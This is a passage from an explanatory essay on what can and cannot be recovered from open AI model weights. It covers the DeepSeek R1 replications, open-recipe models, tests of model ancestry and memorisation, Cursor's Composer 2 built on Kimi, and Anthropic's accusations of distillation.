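In September 2025 DeepSeek published a much fuller account in the journal Nature. The supplementary material gives many of the settings for the 32-billion-weight run that Yu and colleagues had tried to match:

| | DeepSeek | ByteDance and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers used per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates per round | 16 | 16 |
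| Learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Maximum length of an answer | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Penalty for drifting from an earlier version | 0.001 | None |
| AIME 2024 score | 47 | 50 |

The copiers had matched several of DeepSeek's settings without seeing them, perhaps because they are common choices. The difference in maximum answer length may matter more, because DeepSeek's software would have cut off fewer answers. DeepSeek may therefore never have had much of the problem that the copiers solved with their treatment of long answers. The two rows for that treatment account for 9 of the 20 points they gained. The copiers seem to have found a different process with about the same result, much as Soviet engineers did when they couldn't roll the B-29's aluminium.

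DeepSeek had apparently dealt with one of the other problems itself. The later version credits co-author Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clipping range for GRPO and showing that it mattered. Clipping limits changes in probability, and Yu and colleagues also found that limit too tight. DeepSeek's settings for the 32-billion-weight run still don't include a value for the clipping range.

The same version reports the model's scores after each stage of training, which a copier couldn't have learned from the final weights. After the first fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0 on AIME, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero (71.0 in the January paper), but its score for following instructions rose from 46.6 to 71.7. The next stage raised the AIME score to 74.0. Without these figures, a copier who saw the mathematics score fall after the first stage might well have thought he had made a mistake and given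 up on a recipe that was working.

Guo and colleagues also describe how they made the first fine-tuning examples. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and a program kept those with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The larger fine-tuning set had 804,745 examples, almost half of them in mathematics.

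Even the longer account leaves some details unclear. For the reinforcement learning, a table lists 17,000 coding problems, including bug fixes, while the text gives 17,000 competition problems and another 8,000 bug fixes. A copier with the data could count the problems, but DeepSeek printed only some examples and didn't publish the full data sets or the training code.

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming that each processor costs $2 an hour to rent. This covers R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 itself, but not the preparatory experiments with a smaller model or the training of V3-Base. Hugging Face gives about $5.5 million for training V3, so the stages described in the R1 paper added about 5 per cent to that cost.

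Much less is public about the data behind V3-Base. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books. It also says it didn't deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of V3-Base's training, although some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models. Outsiders mostly have to take DeepSeek's word for this, because they can recover only limited evidence about the data from the weights.

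### What helped the copiers most

Yu and colleagues started from Alibaba's base model and had a program check the answers, so R1's weights played no direct part in the training. But they still needed someone else's weights, because without a free base model they would have had to train one themselves, which is the most expensive part of the work.

The paper seems to have helped them more than R1's weights did. It showed that reinforcement learning could work directly on a base model, with very simple rewards and an algorithm that DeepSeek had already published. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, there had been rumours that OpenAI trained o1 this way, but nobody outside the company was clear how it worked. The Bucy panel said that a product gives a copier direction, but in this case the paper gave much more direction than the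 product did.

It also gave the copiers a target. If they hadn't known that DeepSeek scored 47 with the same base model, they might have accepted 30 as the method's limit. An aircraft-parts firm gets the same kind of help from testing its copy beside an original.

Proof that something is possible can also help, but it wasn't enough for most teams in the short term. OpenAI provided that proof when it announced o1 in September 2024, but in January 2025 Guo and colleagues wrote that no published approach had matched o1's general reasoning. Yu and colleagues reported their result only two months after the R1 paper appeared.

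The timing isn't conclusive, because several teams were already working on reasoning models and might have succeeded soon anyway. DeepSeek itself caught up with o1 without OpenAI's weights or a published recipe. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had found some of the same ideas as OpenAI. A team as skilled as DeepSeek's may have needed little help beyond knowing that a reasoning model was possible.

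The answer also depends on what the copier wants. Yu and colleagues wanted to reproduce the training method, and did so only for mathematics and on a model about a twentieth the size of R1. Someone who only wants a capable small model can train one on examples generated with R1's weights. DeepSeek trained the same Alibaba base model on R1's answers and got 72.6 on AIME, far above either team's score with reinforcement learning alone.

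### Open-weight and open-recipe models

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-recipe if its developers release the weights, the training code, the settings and either the data or a way to rebuild it. By this standard, R1 is only open-weight. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are also open-weight families, because their developers generally withhold the exact data, its order and the complete state of the training run. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an open-recipe family.

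Luo and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, also released an open-recipe model of their own, called Puro-2B:

| | R1, January 2025 | R1, after the Nature paper | Puro-2B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training method | Outline | Detailed description | Detailed description |
| Settings | Few | Many | Full configuration |
| Data | No | Descriptions and examples | Data and instructions for rebuilding them |
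| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Intermediate models | No | Test scores only | Yes |

A copier with the full recipe can change one part of the process and train the model again. The Puro-2B team did this with the order of the data. They continued training two copies of a partly trained model on the same pool of text, one in random order and the other with the better-rated text towards the end. With random order, they would have needed to spend about 1.65 times as much to get the same performance. An outsider with only the weights could have measured the model's performance but couldn't have run this comparison.

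Many researchers can't afford to use a recipe even when it is public. Luo and colleagues estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, an open-recipe model with three billion weights, would cost $719,000 in computing. They kept the cost of training Puro-2B to about $6,900, partly by using consumer processors instead of data-centre ones. That figure covers only active training hours, so a team that also had to discover the recipe would have spent more.

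Puro-2B has about two billion weights and performs nearly as well as a small Qwen model from 2024. It shows that publishing a full recipe is practical for a small model. It is weaker evidence about models the size of R1, because training them may involve problems that never arise at two billion weights.

### Whether weights alone count as open source

DeepSeek calls R1 open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. The AI definition requires the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and training the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require the data themselves.

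R1 doesn't appear to meet this definition. In *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, participants pointed out that the training code and the information about the data were missing. The Nature paper has since provided a good deal of information about the later stages of training, but it doesn't include the code and has very little about the text V3-Base was trained on. Another forum participant noted that R1 does qualify as an "Open Model" under a Linux Foundation scheme.

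One can reasonably argue that the weights are open source anyway. With ordinary software, people want the source code because they can't easily change a program without it. Developers usually change a language model by fine-tuning its weights, and few would retrain it from scratch even if they had the data. The licence already lets them use, modify and share the weights.

The main argument against this is that the weights don't let people study how the developer made the model. For example, DeepSeek says it removed about six million mathematical texts from its training data because they overlapped with test questions. An outsider with the data could check whether it had missed any, which matters a lot in judging how far to trust R1's scores. An outsider with only the weights could test whether R1 does worse on new questions, but couldn't see which old ones it had been trained on, or remove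 a source of data to see what difference it made.

Developers often have legal reasons for withholding data. A company may be allowed to train on a web page or an e-book but not to publish a copy of it. The OSI's definition allows for this by requiring only information about the data. Critics think the definition is too weak, because nobody can reproduce a model exactly from a description of its data. A stricter rule would probably exclude most large models, and it would cause problems even for open-recipe ones. The Puro-2B team, for example, released its code and weights under a permissive licence, but warns that the terms for some of its data may be more restrictive.

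## How much of the training can be read from the weights

DeepSeek published R1's weights without its training data, but training on that data produced the weights, so they must contain some evidence of it. Researchers have several ways to extract such evidence from open-weight models. They can identify a model's ancestor with near certainty, but they are much less successful at working out what data a developer used, and most of their methods require a good guess to start with.

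### Whether one model descends from another

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts with that model's weights instead of the random weights used when training from scratch. Enough of the original pattern usually survives fine-tuning for an outsider to recognise it.

The evidence is in the order of the model's hidden units. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of them, and each unit calculates a number from the layer's input using its own row of weights. Their order doesn't affect the output, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, would leave the model's answers unchanged. If two developers train their models separately, then, unit 5 in one has no reason to resemble unit 5 in the other.

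Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. They take the same layer from both models and pair each hidden unit in one with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once.
2. They measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. If they are related, unit 5 mostly pairs with unit 5.
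3. They calculate how likely such a close match would be by chance, and combine the results from all the layers.

The team tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The test identified all 69, and the probability of such matches arising by chance was too small for the computer's usual number format to hold. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training.

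Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. The outputs of a programming model made from Llama 2 differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did. The order of the hidden units is better evidence. It serves no purpose, like the repair patch that Soviet engineers copied from the B-29, so two developers are very unlikely to arrive at the same order independently.

Someone could defeat this test and hide a model's origin by shuffling its units, so Zhu and colleagues devised another. In the layers they studied, each unit has two rows of weights, and shuffling one set of rows breaks the model unless the other set is shuffled the same way. The new test matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of rows, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship after they replaced a layer with one retrained from scratch. It lacks the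 simpler test's mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like chance.

It can also trace parts of a model. Meta made two smaller Llama models by cutting down a larger one, and the researchers matched each layer of the smaller models to the layer it came from in the larger one. With the simpler test, they confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

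These tests show which weights a developer started from, but not what data the developer used. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the tests found no relationship between them. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers would also count as unrelated to that model. DeepSeek made a small model by training Alibaba's base model on answers from R1. The tests should link the small model to Alibaba's base model, but not to R1.

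### Passages the model memorised

Models can store some of their training text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorized text from 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*.

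The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90 per cent chance, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5 per cent (0.9^50). The researchers treated a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token, and ordinary prose is rarely that predictable.

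The results varied greatly. This table shows how much of two novels the researchers could extract from three models, at two levels of probability. The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that contains both novels.

| | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
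|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book from only its opening words. But on average, it has memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages from Books3.

To check that they weren't just detecting predictable writing, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In a book from Books3, it had memorised only famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible, and it had probably learned these quotations from other sources.

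A long memorised passage is therefore strong evidence that the developer trained on that text, though not necessarily on a particular copy of it. Cooper and colleagues concluded that early DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models had very likely been trained on at least parts of some of the books, although the developers hadn't said whether they used Books3.

Failing to extract a passage from a model is weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. *Sandman Slim* was in Books3, yet the researchers extracted no more than 0.4 per cent of it from any model. The method also works best for someone who already has a copy of the book, so it is a poor way to discover a source that nobody suspected.

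### The order of the data

Training on new text partly overwrites what a model learned from earlier text, so models tend to remember later texts better. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues used this tendency to identify a model's ancestor. They worked with Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training order is available. For a large sample of training texts, they compared the probability a model gave each text with the text's place in the order.

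The probabilities of individual texts vary too much to show a trend, but across many texts the trend is clear. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong trend in an unrelated model was about 1 in 100 million or less. One Pythia model showed almost no trend when tested against the training order of a sister model from a separate run.

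A developer who suspects that a competitor's chatbot is a disguised version of its own model can get the evidence by querying the chatbot, without access to its weights. But the test can only confirm an order that somebody already knows, not reconstruct an unknown one.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, came closer to reading the order of training from inside a model. They took 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a meaningless code such as "sjdhf", and wrote questions and answers about facts such as when they were born and what they did. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on each group in turn. Then they asked the model new questions and recorded its intermediate calculations.

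By applying a simple formula to those calculations, the researchers could tell people in the first group from people in the last about 90 per cent of the time, including people they hadn't used to fit the formula. The formula was less accurate for neighbouring groups. The researchers then trained the model on all six groups mixed together, 30 times over. Accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, still better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

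The signal mostly reflects when the model last trained on a group. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group's signal moved to the most recent position. But training on a group for longer also made it look more recent, so a copier could mistake a source the developer used heavily for one used late. The copier would also need some examples with known dates to fit the formula. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the method might be extended to a base model's original training, but they haven't tried it.

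### Public texts that train as well as the hidden ones

A copier who can't recover the hidden data may still be able to find other data that have the same effect in training. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this for fine-tuning. It assumes the copier has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights.

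Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones shows which way fine-tuning moved the model. Imagine a model with only two weights, where fine-tuning raised one by 3 and lowered the other by 1. The movement was (3, −1). The copier can take any public text and calculate how training on it would move the original model. Suppose text A would move it by (2, −1) and text B by (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score:

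Text A: 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7

Text B: 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −5

Text A would push the model in roughly the same direction as the hidden data, and text B would push it away.

The researchers' method, SELECT, builds up a set of texts one at a time, looking for the combination that best matches the overall movement of the weights. Simply choosing the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because many of them are nearly the same. SELECT also repeats the comparison at artificial halfway points between the two sets of weights, because a text that helps early in training may not help later. When a task needs labels, such as the topic of a news story, the copier has the fine-tuned model supply them.

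In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 355 million weights on 10,000 examples to sort news stories into four topics. They then set the news stories aside and used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They retrained the original model on those passages and tested it, and did the same for two other tasks. The last column shows how much of the gap in test results between training on random passages and training on the real data SELECT closed.

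| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories, four topics | 66% | 80% | 88% | 64% |
| Factual articles, 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% | 41% |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 55% | 64% | 81% | 33% |

SELECT also helped when the researchers fine-tuned Llama models to predict ordinary text. They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. For a model with three billion weights, random passages gave 3.3, SELECT 2.3 and the real data 2.0. For a model with one billion weights, SELECT gave 2.61 and simply choosing the most predictable passages gave 2.63, so comparing movements added almost nothing in that case.

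The passages SELECT chose were not much like the hidden data. For the news task, their distance in meaning from the real stories was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. When the researchers replaced all the chosen examples with real ones in a separate check, the distance fell to about 0.69. SELECT had mostly found different data with a similar effect, as one would expect when many processes can give the same product.

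The choice of candidates matters a lot. When the researchers gave SELECT only film reviews to choose from, the model sorted just 36 per cent of the news stories correctly. Knowing the optimizer seems less important. Across nine combinations of optimizers with the smaller Llama model, SELECT's perplexity stayed between 1.97 and 2.73, compared with at least 3.39 for random passages.

But the copier needs the earlier weights. For a base model, these are the random numbers training started from, which developers rarely publish. So a copier couldn't use SELECT to study the training of DeepSeek-V3-Base. He could try it on R1, because the weights of both R1 and V3-Base are public. But the difference between those weights reflects both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and R1 is more than 200 times the size of the largest model in these experiments.

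### The mixture of sources

A developer's mixture is the share of the training data that comes from each source, such as web pages or computer code. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the mixture behind a fine-tuned model. Their method also requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as well as labelled samples from each source:

1. The copier blends the two sets of weights in 15 different proportions. These blends stand in for the intermediate models that the developer didn't release.
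2. For each blend, he calculates how strongly training on each sample would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights.
3. He averages the results for each source. A source that pushes strongly probably made up a large share of the data.
4. He converts the averages into percentages, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network. To train the network, he first has to fine-tune a number of models himself on mixtures he knows.

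The team tested WARP on GPT-2 small and on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. They treated the categories in each of four data sets, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews, as its sources. For each data set, they fine-tuned both models on 40 known mixtures of 5,000 examples.

They measured the average gap between the estimated and true shares. If the true shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the estimates are 45, 27, 16 and 12, the gaps are 5, 3, 4 and 2 percentage points. The average is 3.5 points, or 0.035. The table gives the best version of each method:

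| Method | Average error, BERT | Average error, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Count the samples that seem to have been in the data | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

With an average error of less than five points for BERT, a copier could tell which sources were large and which were small. The GPT-2 result is much weaker, only about a third better than assuming equal shares.

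These averages also include some failures. For both models, WARP was less accurate on two of the four data sets than counting the samples that seemed to have been in the training data. On the data set with the most categories, a collection of questions on ten topics, WARP's error for GPT-2 was 0.063, only slightly below the 0.069 from assuming equal shares. This is discouraging, because the training data for a large model may come from dozens of sources.

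Real intermediate models were less useful than the blends. With a trained network, they gave an error of 0.074 for BERT, compared with 0.046 for the blends. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because blending gives a smoother path than real training, which is noisy. For this purpose, a copier may not need the intermediate models that DeepSeek withheld.

The copier needs a complete list of possible sources. WARP always divides all the data among the sources it has samples of, so if a developer used legal documents and the copier didn't think of them, WARP would assign their share to other sources. The trained network also had to learn from 32 fine-tuned models for each test in the experiments, which is easy with GPT-2 but would be a major project with a model the size of R1. The researchers leave large models to future work.

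### Whether one text was in the data

Membership tests check whether a particular text was in the training data. A model usually predicts its training texts a little better than similar texts it never trained on. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the tester needs a comparison, such as how well the model predicted the same text before fine-tuning.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. Membership tests worked better on larger models but worse on those trained on more data. Extrapolating from this, the researchers predict that most modern language models were trained on too much data for the tests to work reliably on an average text.

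The tests can also fail on a small scale, as they did in the WARP experiments. For GPT-2, counting the samples that seemed to be training data estimated the mixture hardly better than assuming equal shares, even though the researchers had chosen the cut-off that made the test most accurate. The same method worked much better for BERT, so the amount of data isn't the only factor.

A tester can learn more from many texts than from one. Suppose a test gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time. For one text, this is barely better than guessing. For 10,000 independent texts, the test would give about 5,100 right answers, compared with 5,000 for guessing. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 50, so a difference of 100 is fairly good evidence of a real effect. This is why researchers could detect the training order of Pythia and OLMo across many texts but not from individual ones.

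### How much the weights can hold

A model can't store most of its training data if the data contain far more information than the weights can hold. To measure the capacity of a weight, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on strings of random tokens. A random string has no grammar or facts, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. They knew exactly how much information the strings contained and could calculate how much a model had stored from how well it predicted them. As they added more strings, the stored amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

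The 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 could hold about 2.4 trillion bits at 3.6 bits each. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Specifying each token takes about 17 bits, since 2^17 is 131,072. The training data therefore amount to about 250 trillion bits, roughly 100 times what the weights could hold.

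This comparison exaggerates the gap, because text is partly predictable and can be compressed. The report also includes a test of how well the base model predicts a standard collection of text, and the result was 0.548 bits per byte. At that rate, if a token averages four bytes, which is typical of English, the whole training set would compress to about 32 trillion bits, still 13 times the capacity of the weights.

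The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. The models in the researchers' table of capacities had at most seven million weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 100,000 times as many. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gets 2 bits per weight with a different method. It also finds that a model divided into experts, like DeepSeek-V3, holds about 1.3 times less than an ordinary one. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random data, like the 3.6-bit study, but got only about 0.8 bits in small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the likely range.

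| Bits per weight | Capacity of DeepSeek-V3 | Raw data compared with capacity | Compressed data compared with capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.4 trillion bits | 100 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 1.3 trillion bits | 190 times | 24 times |
| 0.8 | 0.5 trillion bits | 470 times | 60 times |

Even by the highest estimate, nobody could recover all the data from the weights. The weights would hold an average of about 8 bits for each 50-token passage, while a compressed passage takes up about 110 bits. The true average must be lower, because the weights also store grammar, facts and everything else the model uses to answer new questions.

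But models memorise some texts much more fully than others. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of one *Harry Potter* book and almost none of *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books would be easier to extract because other sources often quote them. A copier is therefore more likely to recover famous text, which is available elsewhere, than the obscure text that might have distinguished the developer's data.

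Fine-tuning data are much smaller, so capacity isn't the main obstacle to recovering them. Even if DeepSeek's 804,745 fine-tuning examples for R1 averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would contain about 70 billion bits before compression, or 3 per cent of what the weights could hold. All of the examples could fit, but training may not have stored them, and any that it did store may not be extractable.

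### Filters, failed runs and infrastructure

None of these methods recovers the rules a developer used to filter the data. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes DeepSeek's filtering only in general terms. The company removed redundant text while trying to keep the data varied, and increased the share of mathematics and programming. The report doesn't say how similar two pages had to be before DeepSeek deleted one of them. This can't be worked out from the weights either, because the deleted page played no part in training.

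Even a complete list of the texts that DeepSeek kept wouldn't be enough to work out its filtering rule. If a page is missing from the list, a filter may have removed it, or DeepSeek may never have collected it. A copier would also need the rejected pages, and even then several different rules might fit.

Experiments on other models leave no trace in the weights either. Before settling on V3's design, DeepSeek tested whether training a model to predict an extra token at each step helped. It trained two versions of a model with about 229 billion weights on 540 billion tokens each, one with the extra prediction and one without. The version with the extra prediction scored higher on most tests, and DeepSeek used the technique in V3. But V3 started from its own random weights, so nothing from either version carried over. A copier can see that DeepSeek chose the technique, but only the report shows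 what it was compared with and how much it helped. Nobody could learn from V3's weights about any failed designs that DeepSeek tried but didn't report.

The weights also don't show how many processors a company used for training, or how often it had to stop and repair them. According to the report, DeepSeek needed 180,000 hours of processor time for every trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million hours for the whole training set, and spread the experts in each layer across 64 processors. Another company could have done the same calculations on slower processors over a longer time and ended up with practically the same weights.

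## What the weights allow without the recipe

Someone who only wants to use R1 can download the weights and run the model without knowing how DeepSeek filtered its training data. He can make a second copy by duplicating the file, which nobody could do with a bomber or a jet engine.

### Copying a model and training one

At one byte each, R1's 671 billion weights fill about 671 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about nine minutes. Training V3, which has the same base model as R1, took 2.788 million processor-hours, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. That is about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 processors, not counting the earlier research and experiments.

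The copy is also exact. The copier can calculate a checksum, a short code that depends on every part of the file, and compare it with the original's. If they match, he has the same numbers as DeepSeek. He doesn't have to estimate tolerances from a few samples or work out which details matter, and he can make a thousand more copies without scrapping any.

Afrigen also had an almost exact copy of Moderna's mRNA sequence, but it still had to manufacture the molecule and package it. Someone with a weight file can run it on computers that are already on sale, without manufacturing anything.

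The missing recipe therefore mainly limits attempts to improve on R1 and does very little to limit copies of it. A copier who wants a better model has to do some training, and the file contains no instructions for doing it. But he can start from DeepSeek's weights, which saves him the most expensive part of the work.

### A coding model built on Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2. It didn't mention at launch that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot didn't object, and said Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, through a company that hosts models (quoted in Willison, 2026).

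Cursor's research team describes the work in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team chose a base model by testing how well the candidates predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It could do all of this without knowing how Moonshot had trained Kimi. Kimi has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for any one token. The team trained it further in two phases:

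1. It continued the general training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used passages of up to 32,000 tokens for most of this phase and up to 256,000 later, then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks.
2. It applied reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model could edit files, run commands and search the web.

The team used a smaller Qwen model to test whether the first phase helped the second. They gave three copies different amounts of extra training on code, then put all three through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies that predicted Cursor's code better before these steps went on to reach higher rewards.

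The team also had to develop its own process knowledge. For example, it changed how GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, calculates the advantage of an answer. Suppose a model gives 16 correct answers, and 15 get a reward of 1 while the other gets 0.99 because of a trivial style fault. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.0024, so the answer with the fault gets an advantage of −3.87. That is nearly seven times the penalty for a wrong answer in the earlier example, where four of the 16 answers were correct. The team stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which changes the advantage to −0.009.

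Published methods didn't always help. Yu and colleagues improved their model by ignoring answers that the software cut off, but Cursor's team saw no benefit from this in small trials and left it out.

When Cursor tested Composer 2 on two public programming tests, it scored 61.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The company considers these scores comparable to those of leading models. Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights and followed the same recipe. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The ranking is better evidence than Composer 2's scores because Cursor didn't run the test.

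It is harder to say how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. If so, the free weights saved Cursor about a quarter of the total computing, and its own training used the rest. Cursor had just faced criticism for not mentioning Kimi, so it had a reason to emphasise its own contribution. The figure also leaves out the data Moonshot collected and the experiments it ran before training Kimi, which Cursor didn't have to repeat.

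During Cursor's training of Composer 2, both the model's average score and its best score from several attempts rose, which is some evidence that the training added new abilities. Critics of reinforcement learning argue that it mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If that were all it did here, the average score should have risen but the best score should hardly have changed.

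### Distillation with and without the weights

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and released them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they outperform the original developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The one based on Alibaba's 32-billion-weight model came within about seven points of R1 on AIME.

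Distillation can also take very little compute. DeepSeek used models from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning after its main training. All of this later training took 5,000 processor-hours, less than 0.2 per cent of V3's total, though the figure may not include generating the examples.

A copier who has the weights can learn more from each answer than one who only buys access. Suppose a model gives "large" a 60 per cent probability of being the next word in a sentence, "big" 30 and "huge" 10. The copier with the weights can read all three numbers and train his own model to match them. Cursor did something similar when it added layers to speed up Composer 2 and trained them to match the main model's exact probabilities. A customer who sees only the finished text gets one word, and would have to repeat the question about 100 times to estimate the 60 per cent to within about five points.

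Even so, rivals seem to find plain text valuable. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, whose weights it keeps secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
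| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell access. One service managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

Some requests collected good answers to use as training examples, and others generated tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade answers against a list of criteria. This grading replaced the program that scored R1's mathematics, and a copier can use it for tasks with no single correct answer.

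These numbers are small compared with a base model's training data. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. The companies still needed base models of their own. DeepSeek's share looks especially small, at less than a fifth of the number of examples in R1's larger fine-tuning set. But a carefully chosen example can be worth much more than an ordinary web page, so the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained.

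Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it gives no measurements of how much any model improved. It has an interest in the claim because it competes with all three companies and supports tighter export controls on chips. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check those records.

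The legal position is also less clear than the word "attacks" suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law, but in its post Anthropic mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies routinely apply to their own models.

Moonshot makes Kimi, so some of Claude's abilities may have reached Composer 2 through the Kimi weights. This would be hard to prove, because ancestry tests like those of Zhu and colleagues could link Composer 2 to Kimi but not Kimi to Claude.

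### Chips, engineers and ageing

A copied model is no use without processors to run it on. Hugging Face reported that R1, running on 32 processors, handled one request per processor at a time. At that rate, a company would need 10,000 processors to serve 10,000 people at once. Efficient software can greatly reduce that number, but writing it takes skills that the weights don't provide.

Training a successor takes more engineering. When a model works on long coding tasks, some attempts finish much later than others, and processors would sit idle if training waited for the slowest. Cursor therefore had some machines generate attempts while others updated the weights. But a long attempt may then come from an outdated version of the model, which can make training unstable. Cursor solved this by sending new weights to the generating machines even in the middle of an attempt, a method nobody could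 have learned from Kimi's weights.

Weights also become outdated, because a downloaded model stays the same while its developer trains the next one. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from an older one, and says that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Someone with a stolen copy of the old weights couldn't have switched. If the leading developers use four times as much computing each year, for example, they will be training models with 16 times as much two years after a theft. But Cursor built two products in a row on Kimi K2.5, which suggests that old weights can stay useful for a while.

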